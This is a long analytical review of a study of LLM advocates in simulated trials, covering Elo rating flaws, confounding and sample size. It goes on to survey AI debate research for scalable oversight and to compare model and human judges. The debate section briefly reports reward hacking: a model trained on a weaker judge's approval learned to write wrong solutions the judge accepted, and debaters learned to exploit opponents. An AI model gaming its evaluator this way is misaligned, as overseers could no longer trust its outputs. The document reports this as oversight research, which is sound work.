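Suppose John Doe's trial were the first in a new set of ratings. The confidence of 0.65 gives a *K*′ of 36.8. Both sides start with equal ratings, so each defence trait gains 36.8 × 0.5 = 18.4 points and each prosecution trait loses 18.4. "Charismatic" and "folksy" were on both sides, so they stay at 1500, while "pedantic" rises to 1518.4 and "moralistic" falls to 1481.6. Siedler also keeps separate prosecution and defence ratings for each trait, so the defence rating for "charismatic" would rise and its prosecution rating would fall.

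Like the orchestrator's reward, the ratings depend on the judge's confidence as well as on who wins. An ordinary Elo system would give equal ratings to two sides that each win half their trials. In this system, if the judge's confidence is 0.9 when the first side wins and 0.6 when the second wins, the first side's rating settles about 42 points above the second's.

An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to others from the same pool, the group of competitors who played each other. In Siedler's overall ratings, the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, so the nine traits always average 1500, however skilled the advocates are overall. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a paper on rating language models, likewise notes that only differences on the Elo scale are meaningful. Siedler keeps a separate pool for each combination of model, number of traits, number of rounds,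 and whether advocates work alone or in teams, and says he does not compare ratings across models.

### Averages of the best traits

Siedler's summary table reports an average rating for each condition, such as "2 Traits" or "3 Rounds". Siedler took the rating of the highest-rated trait in each of seven set-ups, and the table averages those ratings rather than the ratings for all the traits or all the trials.

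| Model | Side | Traits | Rounds | Best prosecution trait | Best defence trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Single | 1 | 1 | 1706.0 | 1547.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Single | 1 | 2 | 1665.2 | 1544.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Single | 1 | 3 | 1693.0 | 1530.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Team | 1 | 2 | 1710.5 | 1567.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Team | 1 | 3 | 1691.8 | 1599.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single | 2 | 3 | 1789.4 | 1847.3 |
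| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Team | 2 | 3 | 1782.7 | 1923.4 |

The five DeepSeek prosecution ratings add up to 8,466.5, and dividing by five gives 1693.3, the published DeepSeek average. The two Gemini ratings average 1786.05, which Siedler reports as 1786.1. The same method reproduces every other row of the summary to within a tenth of a point.

The best rating in a pool measures how far one trait outperformed the others. It is a poor measure of how persuasive the whole set-up was, and luck inflates it, because the top trait out of nine has usually been lucky.

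Elo ratings also depend on the order of the results, which suits chess players, whose ability changes, but not a model with fixed instructions, which stays the same. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 contests between two competitors and reshuffled the results. The ratings were stable when one competitor won 60 per cent of the time, but when the two were almost equal, a single ordering could rank the weaker one higher. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 100 orderings, which Siedler does not report doing. *am-ELO* (2025) traces such errors to the way Elo updates ratings rather than to the data.

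By a rough calculation, with *K* fixed at 32 and opponents whose ratings do not move, a rating keeps fluctuating around its proper value with a standard deviation of about √(32 × 400 / (2 ln 10)), or 53 points, however many trials there are. Among nine equally good traits, the top one would then be nearly 80 points above the average by luck alone. Siedler could avoid the ordering problem by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the ratings at once from the complete results and is now standard for ranking language models.

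### One trait or two, DeepSeek or Gemini

Siedler reports that sides with two traits consistently outperform sides with one. The average ratings are 1786.1 against 1693.3 for the prosecution, and 1885.3 against 1558.0 for the defence. The rows that compare Gemini with DeepSeek contain the same four numbers, because both two-trait set-ups used Gemini and all five one-trait set-ups used DeepSeek. The number of traits is therefore confounded with the model. The higher ratings could come from the extra trait, the change of model, or both, and it is impossible to determine which from these seven set-ups.

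The comparison would be doubtful even with a single model, because one-trait and two-trait sides were in separate pools and never argued against each other.

The formula can also widen the spread of ratings in a two-trait pool. Suppose "quantitative" improves a side's chances by the equivalent of 100 rating points. In a one-trait pool, the trait's rating settles 100 points above the average. In a two-trait pool, the trait supplies only half of its side's rating, so it must settle 200 points above the average to produce the same prediction. If a trait has the same influence when paired with another as it has alone, the best ratings will be higher in the two-trait pool even though no side argues better.

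### The advantage of three rounds

The same confounding affects the comparison by number of rounds. Siedler ran Gemini only with three rounds, so its high ratings raise only the three-round average. The next table leaves Gemini out.

| Rounds | Prosecution, published | Prosecution, DeepSeek only | Defence, published | Defence, DeepSeek only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1706.0 | 1706.0 | 1547.3 | 1547.3 |
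| 2 | 1687.9 | 1687.9 | 1556.0 | 1556.0 |
| 3 | 1739.2 | 1692.4 | 1725.3 | 1565.2 |

For the prosecution, the highest rating now comes from a single round rather than three. For the defence, the gain from using three rounds instead of one falls from 178 points to 18. Even that gain depends on including the teams, which Siedler did not test with one round. Among single advocates, the best defence rating fell slightly with each added round, from 1547.3 to 1544.9 and then 1530.6.

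Elo ratings are a poor way to answer this question because both sides get the extra rounds, and they can't both win more often as a result. Siedler's better evidence for three rounds is the share of verdicts that changed on a second run, which doesn't depend on ratings.

### Mixed teams

None of the published tables compares mixed teams with uniform ones. Siedler cites the summary table as evidence that mixed teams do better, but that table compares teams with single advocates and two traits with one. He also names successful pairings, such as a rhetorician with a diplomat, but gives no win rates for them. Although the paper describes 84 three-trait combinations, three-trait teams appear in only one table, as a baseline for the orchestrator. They score slightly below the two-trait baseline there (1869.1 against 1885.3), which doesn't suggest that more variety helps.

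The data allow a fairer comparison of teams with single advocates, because three pairs of set-ups differ only in that respect. The best defence trait had a higher rating in the team in all three pairs, by 22, 69 and 76 points. The best prosecution trait was rated 45 points higher in the team in one pair, but 1 and 7 points lower in the others. The defence results are consistent enough to justify another experiment. But teams and single advocates also had separate pools, so the gap may only mean that the choice of trait matters more in a team.

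### Which traits helped

The evidence for "quantitative" is the strongest in the paper. The trait ranked first for the defence in six of the seven set-ups, with both models. If all nine traits were equally good and the set-ups were independent, the chance of at least one trait doing this would be about 1 in 9,000. The set-ups reuse the same ten cases, so they are not independent, but luck in the ratings is still an unlikely explanation.

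It is less clear why the trait helped, since quantitative advocates may have won with invented figures. Siedler could test this by having a person mark every number in the transcripts that isn't in the record, then checking whether speeches containing those numbers won more often.

The case for "charismatic" is weaker. Siedler cites rankings by defence rating and by overall rating, but "charismatic" does not rank first in any set-up in either. It ranks first for the prosecution in three of the seven set-ups, including both that used Gemini. These results would fit the narrower claim that charisma may help prosecutors, especially when Gemini plays every part.

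Siedler also asked DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5 to rank the traits in every possible group of three. A trait earned two points for first place and one for second. The scores show which traits the models rate as important, which may differ from the traits that win trials.

### The orchestrator and its baseline

Siedler compares the orchestrator with the best fixed defences.

| Defence | Average rating | Win rate |
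|---|---|---|
| Best fixed, two traits | 1885.3 | 37.5% |
| Best fixed, three traits | 1869.1 | 36.2% |
| Orchestrator | 1912.4 | 41.1% |

DeepSeek played every part in the orchestrator's training trials, but the two-trait baseline of 1885.3 is the Gemini average from the summary table. The corresponding DeepSeek average is 1558.0. Unless Siedler switched the orchestrator to Gemini for the final test, which he does not mention, the comparison breaks his rule against comparing ratings across models. The opponents also differed: the orchestrator trained against prosecutions with three random traits, while the two-trait defences faced two-trait prosecutions.

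The baseline also mixes two set-ups. Its rating of 1885.3 is the average for Gemini's single advocate and its team, but another table shows that the win rate of 37.5 per cent is for the team alone. The team's best trait has a rating of 1923.4, which is 11 points higher than the orchestrator's.

It is also unclear how Siedler rated traits that the orchestrator had just invented. A new trait such as "calm-analyst" would start at 1500 and could gain at most 48 points in a trial, so it would need many wins to get near 1900.

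Siedler adds that the orchestrator's traits did better in 62 per cent of "matched evaluations". If these were trials of the same case against the same prosecution, judged by the same model, this would be the best evidence for the orchestrator. But he doesn't explain the matching or give the number of evaluations. The rising reward during training suggests that the orchestrator learned to score better with DeepSeek, but it doesn't show whether the orchestrator came to outscore a good fixed team.

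### How many trials the comparison needs

The win rates avoid the problems with Elo, but 41.1 and 37.5 per cent are close together. The usual formula for the number of independent trials needed with each defence is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of the same kind. With these win rates, the formula gives

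7.85 × (0.242 + 0.234) / 0.036² ≈ 2,900

Siedler does not report how many trials produced each win rate. If there were 500 for each defence, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points, well above the observed 3.6.

The figure of 2,900 also assumes that every trial is independent, and trials of the same case are not. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, cite the standard correction, known as the design effect:

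1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of trials per case, and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts in the same case. Spreading 2,900 trials over ten cases gives 290 per case. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 289 = 29.9, so the 2,900 trials provide as much information as about 97 independent ones. Running more trials per case would add little, because at that correlation ten cases can't provide more information than 10 / 0.1 = 100 independent trials.

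Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the margin of error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled after allowing for the shared passages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan around the number of independent units rather than the raw count of responses.

Comparing the two defences within each case, as Miller recommends, recovers some precision, but the orchestrator may still help more in some cases than in others. If its advantage varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then even unlimited trials of ten cases could reliably detect only an average advantage of about

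2.8 × 10 / √10 ≈ 9 points

That is more than twice the difference Siedler reports.

The calculation itself becomes unreliable with as few cases as Siedler's ten. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. According to Didenko and colleagues, the common corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 groups a test that should give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gives them 8 to 12 per cent.

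### A best defence that usually loses

The best defence wins only 37.5 per cent of its trials, while the best prosecution wins 63.8 per cent. If the two sides had equal chances on average, the best defence should win more than half. Something other than the advocates' traits must therefore favour the prosecution.

The evidence in the ten cases may favour the side that brings them. In Rita Holmes's shoplifting case, for example, the receipt shows unpaid items, and a sensible judge might convict her whichever model defends her. Or the judge model may be biased towards "guilty" or towards the side that speaks first.

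The civil cases could help show whether a judge follows the evidence or favours whoever brings the case. In one, Greenfield Corp. sues Alex Cruz for failing to deliver software, and Cruz replies that the requirements were incomplete. A researcher could keep the facts and have Cruz sue Greenfield for payment instead. A judge that follows the evidence should mostly favour the same party in both versions. If it sides with Greenfield in the first and Cruz in the second, it is favouring the plaintiff.

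A lean toward one side also changes what a win rate means. Suppose the defence always loses the same five of the ten cases. An overall win rate of 37.5 per cent then means that it won 75 per cent of the trials in the other five. Only those five cases would provide evidence about persuasion, which makes an already small sample smaller.

The ratings are hard to reconcile with the win rate. In the Gemini team set-up, the top defence trait has a rating of 1923.4 and the top prosecution trait 1782.7, yet the paper lists the top defence trait's win rate as only 37.5 per cent. That figure may be the win rate for all defences in the set-up. If so, it would be more direct evidence of a lean towards the prosecution, but it would be the wrong baseline for the orchestrator.

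### Steady verdicts and correct verdicts

Siedler checked the judge's reliability and found that fresh runs agreed more than 85 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two judges that ignored the case and each convicted 62.5 per cent of defendants at random would agree 0.625² + 0.375² = 53 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, an agreement of 85 per cent gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, which is respectable but less impressive than the raw figure.

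An average can also hide a few very unstable cases. A judge that always gave the same verdict in seven cases and tossed a coin in the other three would agree with itself 85 per cent of the time. Real judge models behave somewhat like this. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the model's usual one. For half the pairs, no more than about 5 per cent differed, but for one pair 56 per cent did. Yagubyan shuffled the answers, so order effects may explain some of the changes. Siedler's agreement figures would be more useful if reported case by case, because the unstable cases are probably the ones where advocacy can change the result.

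Reversed verdicts fell from 23 per cent with one round to 8 per cent with three, a difference large enough that about 90 independent reruns at each length would detect it. This drop is the best support for using three rounds, if Siedler used the same model at both lengths, which he does not specify.

Neither result shows that the verdicts are valid. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judge models on general benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest reliability (0.992 out of 1) but also the strongest position bias. It chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose it half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Siedler's two judges, had the weakest position bias, which is reassuring. But Norman and colleagues did not test whether it favours conviction or rewards invented figures, and a judge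 could do either consistently.

### What a better rerun could establish

Siedler presents his cases as a setting for "mechanism discovery", and the study is valuable for that purpose because it offers a trial that is cheap to run and easy to adjust, and a promising lead in the "quantitative" trait. The limits he lists include sensitivity to prompt wording, simplified cases, a single judge and the risk of self-preference. The list omits the confounding of the model with the number of traits, but he published the ratings that reveal it.

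Fixing that problem would take only four more set-ups: DeepSeek with two traits and Gemini with one, each as a single advocate and as a team, all with three rounds. Each set-up should face the same plain prosecution before the same unrelated judge, and the researcher should record win rates for each case. The researcher could then measure the effect of a second trait separately for each model, and could do the same for the number of rounds by adding one-round and two-round trials with Gemini.

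If a mixed team of "quantitative", "charismatic" and "methodical" advocates wins often, the "quantitative" trait alone may be the reason. To test whether variety helps, the team's record should be compared with those of three uniform teams, one for each trait. Variety has helped only if the mixed team does better than the best of them.

The rerun also needs many more cases. Assume again that the orchestrator's advantage varies by 10 percentage points between cases, and that individual verdicts vary about as much as if the judge gave its usual verdict four times in five. With ten trials of each case for each defence, Miller's formula then gives about 250 cases to detect a difference of 3.6 points. That is roughly 5,000 trials, fewer than Siedler ran on his ten cases.

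## Testing whether argument leads the judge to the right answer

When one advocate wins more often than another, advocacy is affecting the verdicts, but it could be moving them towards the truth or away from it. In an invented example, two advocates of unequal skill argue questions with known answers, and each has the right side half the time. The judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the stronger advocate has the right side and 55 per cent when the weaker one does, or 72.5 per cent overall. The stronger advocate therefore wins 90 per cent of the time with the right side and 45 per cent with the wrong one, or 67.5 per cent overall.

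Another judge might give the stronger advocate 67.5 per cent of the verdicts regardless of which side is right. This judge would have the same persuadability score, 0.175, but would be right only half the time. A researcher would need to know the right answers to tell the two judges apart.

The average of 72.5 per cent also hides how much the choice of advocate matters. Before the first judge, a party with the truth on its side wins 90 per cent of the time with the stronger advocate and 55 per cent with the weaker one, so a study should report both figures.

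### Questions with known answers

Debate experiments use questions that someone has already settled. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems, where tests show whether a program works, and logic puzzles with a hidden solution.

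For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no specialists checked the pairs.

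*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes the experiment closest to a criminal trial, which uses detective stories. Two models accuse different suspects, one of whom is the culprit. Both have the full story, and each gives three speeches: a reconstruction of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal. The evidence allows competing interpretations, as it often does in court, but the story has a known solution.

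### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model acts as an adviser and argues for an answer the researcher has assigned, which is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask the adviser questions, but nobody argues the other side. In the 2023 experiments with people that introduced this comparison, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

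Elasky and colleagues point out that this comparison can make debate look better than it is, because the adviser has to defend answers it would not have chosen. In their own experiments, the adviser defends a solution it worked out itself. It is also useful to compare the judge's answer after a debate with its answer before hearing any argument, since a debate can be better than a misleading adviser and still be worse than no argument at all.

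### Whether a lie is easier to expose than to defend

Supporters of debate argue that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that each debater can keep narrowing the dispute to a flaw in the other's argument, until it is simple enough for a person to judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that the case for debate depends on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

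The main objection is that a skilled advocate can build a false argument that takes too long to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which a conclusion is true if most of the papers in a field support it. Alice claims that two-thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of them. Bob picks one paper at random from those she counts as supportive, and his chance of catching a false report is at least

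(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

A few such checks will probably expose Alice. But if she claims that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, one false report is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

Li and colleagues propose rules under which Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The proof applies only when a less sensitive argument exists, so it does not cover a true claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99. This limit could matter in a criminal case built on a long chain of circumstantial evidence, because one false link may destroy it.

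Models may not learn to be honest even when honesty is the best strategy in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play by an earlier set of rules with a weaker guarantee. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the other player or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

Carro and colleagues found some indirect evidence against the idea that truth has an advantage. They had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it, with some copies told to start from a false belief. When only one copy was right, it gave up its answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while a copy that was the only one wrong corrected itself 17.7 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed different models, where 11.1 per cent of the outnumbered judges who were right changed their answer, compared with 27.8 per cent of those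 who were wrong.

### How people respond to debates

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and could cite both accurate and misleading web pages. Each session had three rounds, and participants could ask questions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in 448 sessions with a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, in 448 sessions with a single adviser. The fall was small because two large, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. According to the published counts, an adviser arguing for the truth raised accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, and one arguing for a falsehood lowered it from 61 to 37 per cent.

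The adviser's poor result therefore depends on its being wrong half the time. An adviser that was right about 70 per cent of the time would do as well as the debates, if people responded to it in the same way. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how much to trust the adviser.

Debate also gave people a better sense of how confident to be than a single adviser did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is lower when confidence matches accuracy. Participants scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50 per cent confidence.

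Part of debate's ten-point lead may come from the choice of participants. The researchers ran the adviser sessions first, then selected 51 of the 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people were only about two points more accurate before seeing any arguments, but they may have read the arguments more carefully. The lead was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, though that difference could be due to chance.

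Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments. The main result comes from 92 of them, who each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among 80 other people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

In the debate group, 19 people (35 per cent of those who started out wrong) corrected their answer, and four (11 per cent of those who started out right) gave up a right one. With the single adviser, these figures were 41 and 44 per cent, so people often changed their minds but were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

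These changes are better evidence for debate than the final scores are. With only 92 people, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. A group that starts at 41 per cent would also rise to about 50 per cent if its members guessed again. But guessing would change right and wrong answers equally often, and the debates did not.

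The single adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with the single adviser, and from 58 to 68 after a debate.

### When a weaker model is the judge

Early experiments with model judges were encouraging. In a 2024 experiment reported by Quanta Magazine, judge models were right 76 per cent of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, and 54 per cent of the time without a debate. The debaters could see a text that the judges could not. The models used in that experiment are now well out of date.

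Rahman and colleagues also gave their Covid-19 debates to model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent when it played a person with a given background and set of beliefs and the debaters knew this. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 70.7 per cent, 19 points higher than with a single adviser.

Only model judges assessed the climate claims in this study. Wrong advisers sharply reduced accuracy on these claims too, and debate generally made the drop smaller. The set contained 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that always answered "true" would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for true and false claims.

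Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answers before and after the debate and found much less benefit. The table shows the percentage of right answers from five model judges that had not been told what to believe, with the human result for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 |
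| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 |
| People | 41 | 58 |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2 changed by a statistically significant amount. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the one model tested with both methods, debate was no better than a single adviser. After the debate, the five models in the table were still far more accurate than people, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly.

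To leave more room for improvement, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. After the debates, these judges' accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among people who actually held a false belief. The models' instructions also told them to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may have been playing its assigned role rather than failing to follow the argument.

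Elasky and colleagues tested judges on tasks the judges could check for themselves. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic, the same model in a different role, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model sees the task and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over a single adviser |
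|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge did some checking of its own in at least 91 per cent of its correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after hearing an adviser, but in only 31 per cent after a debate. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working out who was right.

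This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the results don't show which matters more. In an online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers say more simply that debate helped once the judge was capable enough.

Rebuttals made almost no difference in the pairings that benefited. The judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. A single independent criticism therefore provided most of the benefit with less computation.

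### Why the results differ

The studies measure improvement against different baselines. Rahman and colleagues found that debate was better than an adviser who was wrong half the time, which is a low standard. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the model judges had to improve on their own answers, most of which were already right.

Whether argument leads the judge to the right answer also depends on the type of question. A judge can test a program on an example the critic suggests, but it cannot check a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s from the debate alone. It has to rely on what it already knows or on which debater sounds more credible.

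Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. This fits the results from their human participants, who knew little about the topics, and from the 2024 experiment with a hidden text. But a judge that knows too little may be unable to assess the arguments, which could explain why Gemma did so badly. The researchers did not vary the knowledge gap on its own, and people and models differ in many other ways.

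Young (2026) argues mathematically in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that debate offers little advantage over a single model when the debaters have learned from identical material. People did benefit from debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but this does not contradict the theory because the debates were compared with an adviser who was often wrong.

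The debaters in these recent studies had no training in debate. Such training can change the result. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the same model trained to oppose the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the correct answers.

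The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful explanation. An extra round of debate helped to protect an even weaker judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter during training even if they add little when untrained models argue.

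### What carries over to a courtroom

The most directly applicable finding is that the judge needs a way to check what the advocates say. Siedler's judge reads only the two sides' summaries, so it can compare them with each other but not with the evidence. Giving the judge the case record would be a simple improvement. Word limits are also sensible when advocates learn from verdicts, as Siedler's orchestrator does.

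The gains Elasky and colleagues found may be smaller in court. Their critic could agree with a good solution, so its disagreement was a sign that something was wrong. A defence lawyer disputes the charge whether or not the client is guilty. Experiments with assigned sides are closer to a trial in this respect, and their results with model judges are mixed.

These accuracy results do not apply directly to legal questions with no agreed answer, such as the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 study because a change of opinion on them would not necessarily show better judgment.

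Disputes about facts have right answers, but a criminal court also applies a burden of proof. In the detective stories, one of the two suspects is always guilty, so the judge only has to choose the more likely culprit. This resembles the civil standard of proof more than the criminal one, which may require the court to acquit the more likely culprit.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a criminal trial. Suppose 50 out of 100 defendants are guilty and two judges each reach 80 correct verdicts, but one wrongly convicts 20 innocent people while the other wrongly acquits 20 guilty people. Criminal courts would treat the first judge's errors as much worse. Elasky and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, and courtroom studies should too. In the pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about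 the same share of correct ones.

A researcher could test whether a judge model applies the burden of proof by writing two versions of John Doe's case. Both stipulate that Doe attacked his co-worker without provocation. In the first version, camera footage clearly shows the attack. In the second, the footage is missing, two witnesses blame Doe, and an equally credible third blames the co-worker. The right verdict is guilty in the first version and not guilty in the second, although Doe did the same thing in both. A judge that convicts him both times is probably choosing the more likely story instead of applying the criminal standard. Running each version twice, with the stronger advocate prosecuting once and defending once, would show whether a skilled prosecutor can talk the judge out of a reasonable doubt.

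## Comparing model judges and jurors with human ones

A judge model that applies the burden of proof perfectly could still be a poor stand-in for human judges and jurors, who do not always follow the rules. Giving the model and people the same case file is the most direct way to find out how their decisions differ.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting atrocities by supplying the forces that committed them. The judges had to decide whether the conviction required proof that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

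The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction because it did not require the prosecution to prove specific direction. Others received a decision that did require this proof. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was persuasive but not binding. The defendant's later attitude was legally irrelevant, although a judge might conceivably have read remorse as a clue to his intent.

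*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023) compared these judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran then gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. The model received the facts, the briefs and the statute in full, but used its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because they were too long for it.

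The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The figures for judges and students are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran published.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% |
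| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76 per cent when it did not. The defendant's character made little difference, with the model upholding 90 per cent of convictions for the sympathetic defendant and 84 per cent for the unsympathetic one. The students also followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

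The human judges did the opposite, upholding the unsympathetic defendant's conviction in 14 of 15 decisions and the sympathetic one's in only 9 of 16, a gap of 37 percentage points. The 2016 paper gives 45 per cent; the data behind the table include a correction for three judges who chose to reverse but gave reasons for upholding. Law professors had predicted, as the models did, that the precedent would matter more to judges than the defendant.

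With 31 judges, the margin of error on that gap is about 27 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from the version in which the precedent supported convicting Horvat. If three of the six judges who freed him in that version had upheld his conviction, the overall gap would have been 18 points. The finding that precedent hardly affected the judges has better support. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found hardly any effect.

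None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a researcher who read only those would have missed its influence. Language models learn about judging largely from such texts. In a 2026 lecture, Posner blamed this "official story" for the models' strictness, according to the University of Chicago Law School's report *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

GPT-4o resembled the students less closely in its explanations than in its verdicts. It cited precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and never mentioned policy (the effect of a ruling on future behaviour). The students cited precedent in 63 per cent of theirs and policy just as often.

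Individual verdicts by GPT-4o were not very repeatable. When Posner and Saran reran the 100 trials with the same seeds, 24 verdicts changed. Given the rates in the table, two independent sets of runs would differ in about 20 verdicts out of 100, so fixing the seeds apparently did not make the verdicts more repeatable. The effects of precedent and sympathy stayed about the same, which makes the averages more trustworthy than any single decision.

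### Trying to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges'. For each version of the case, they compared how often GPT-4o and the judges upheld the conviction, then averaged the differences. With the original prompt, the average difference was 21 percentage points.

Asking GPT-4o to predict the judges' decisions instead of deciding the case itself did not help. It estimated that 18 of 25 judges would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. Its average of 71 per cent was close to the real judges' 74 per cent, but it entirely missed the pattern across the four versions, which a comparison of averages alone would not have shown.

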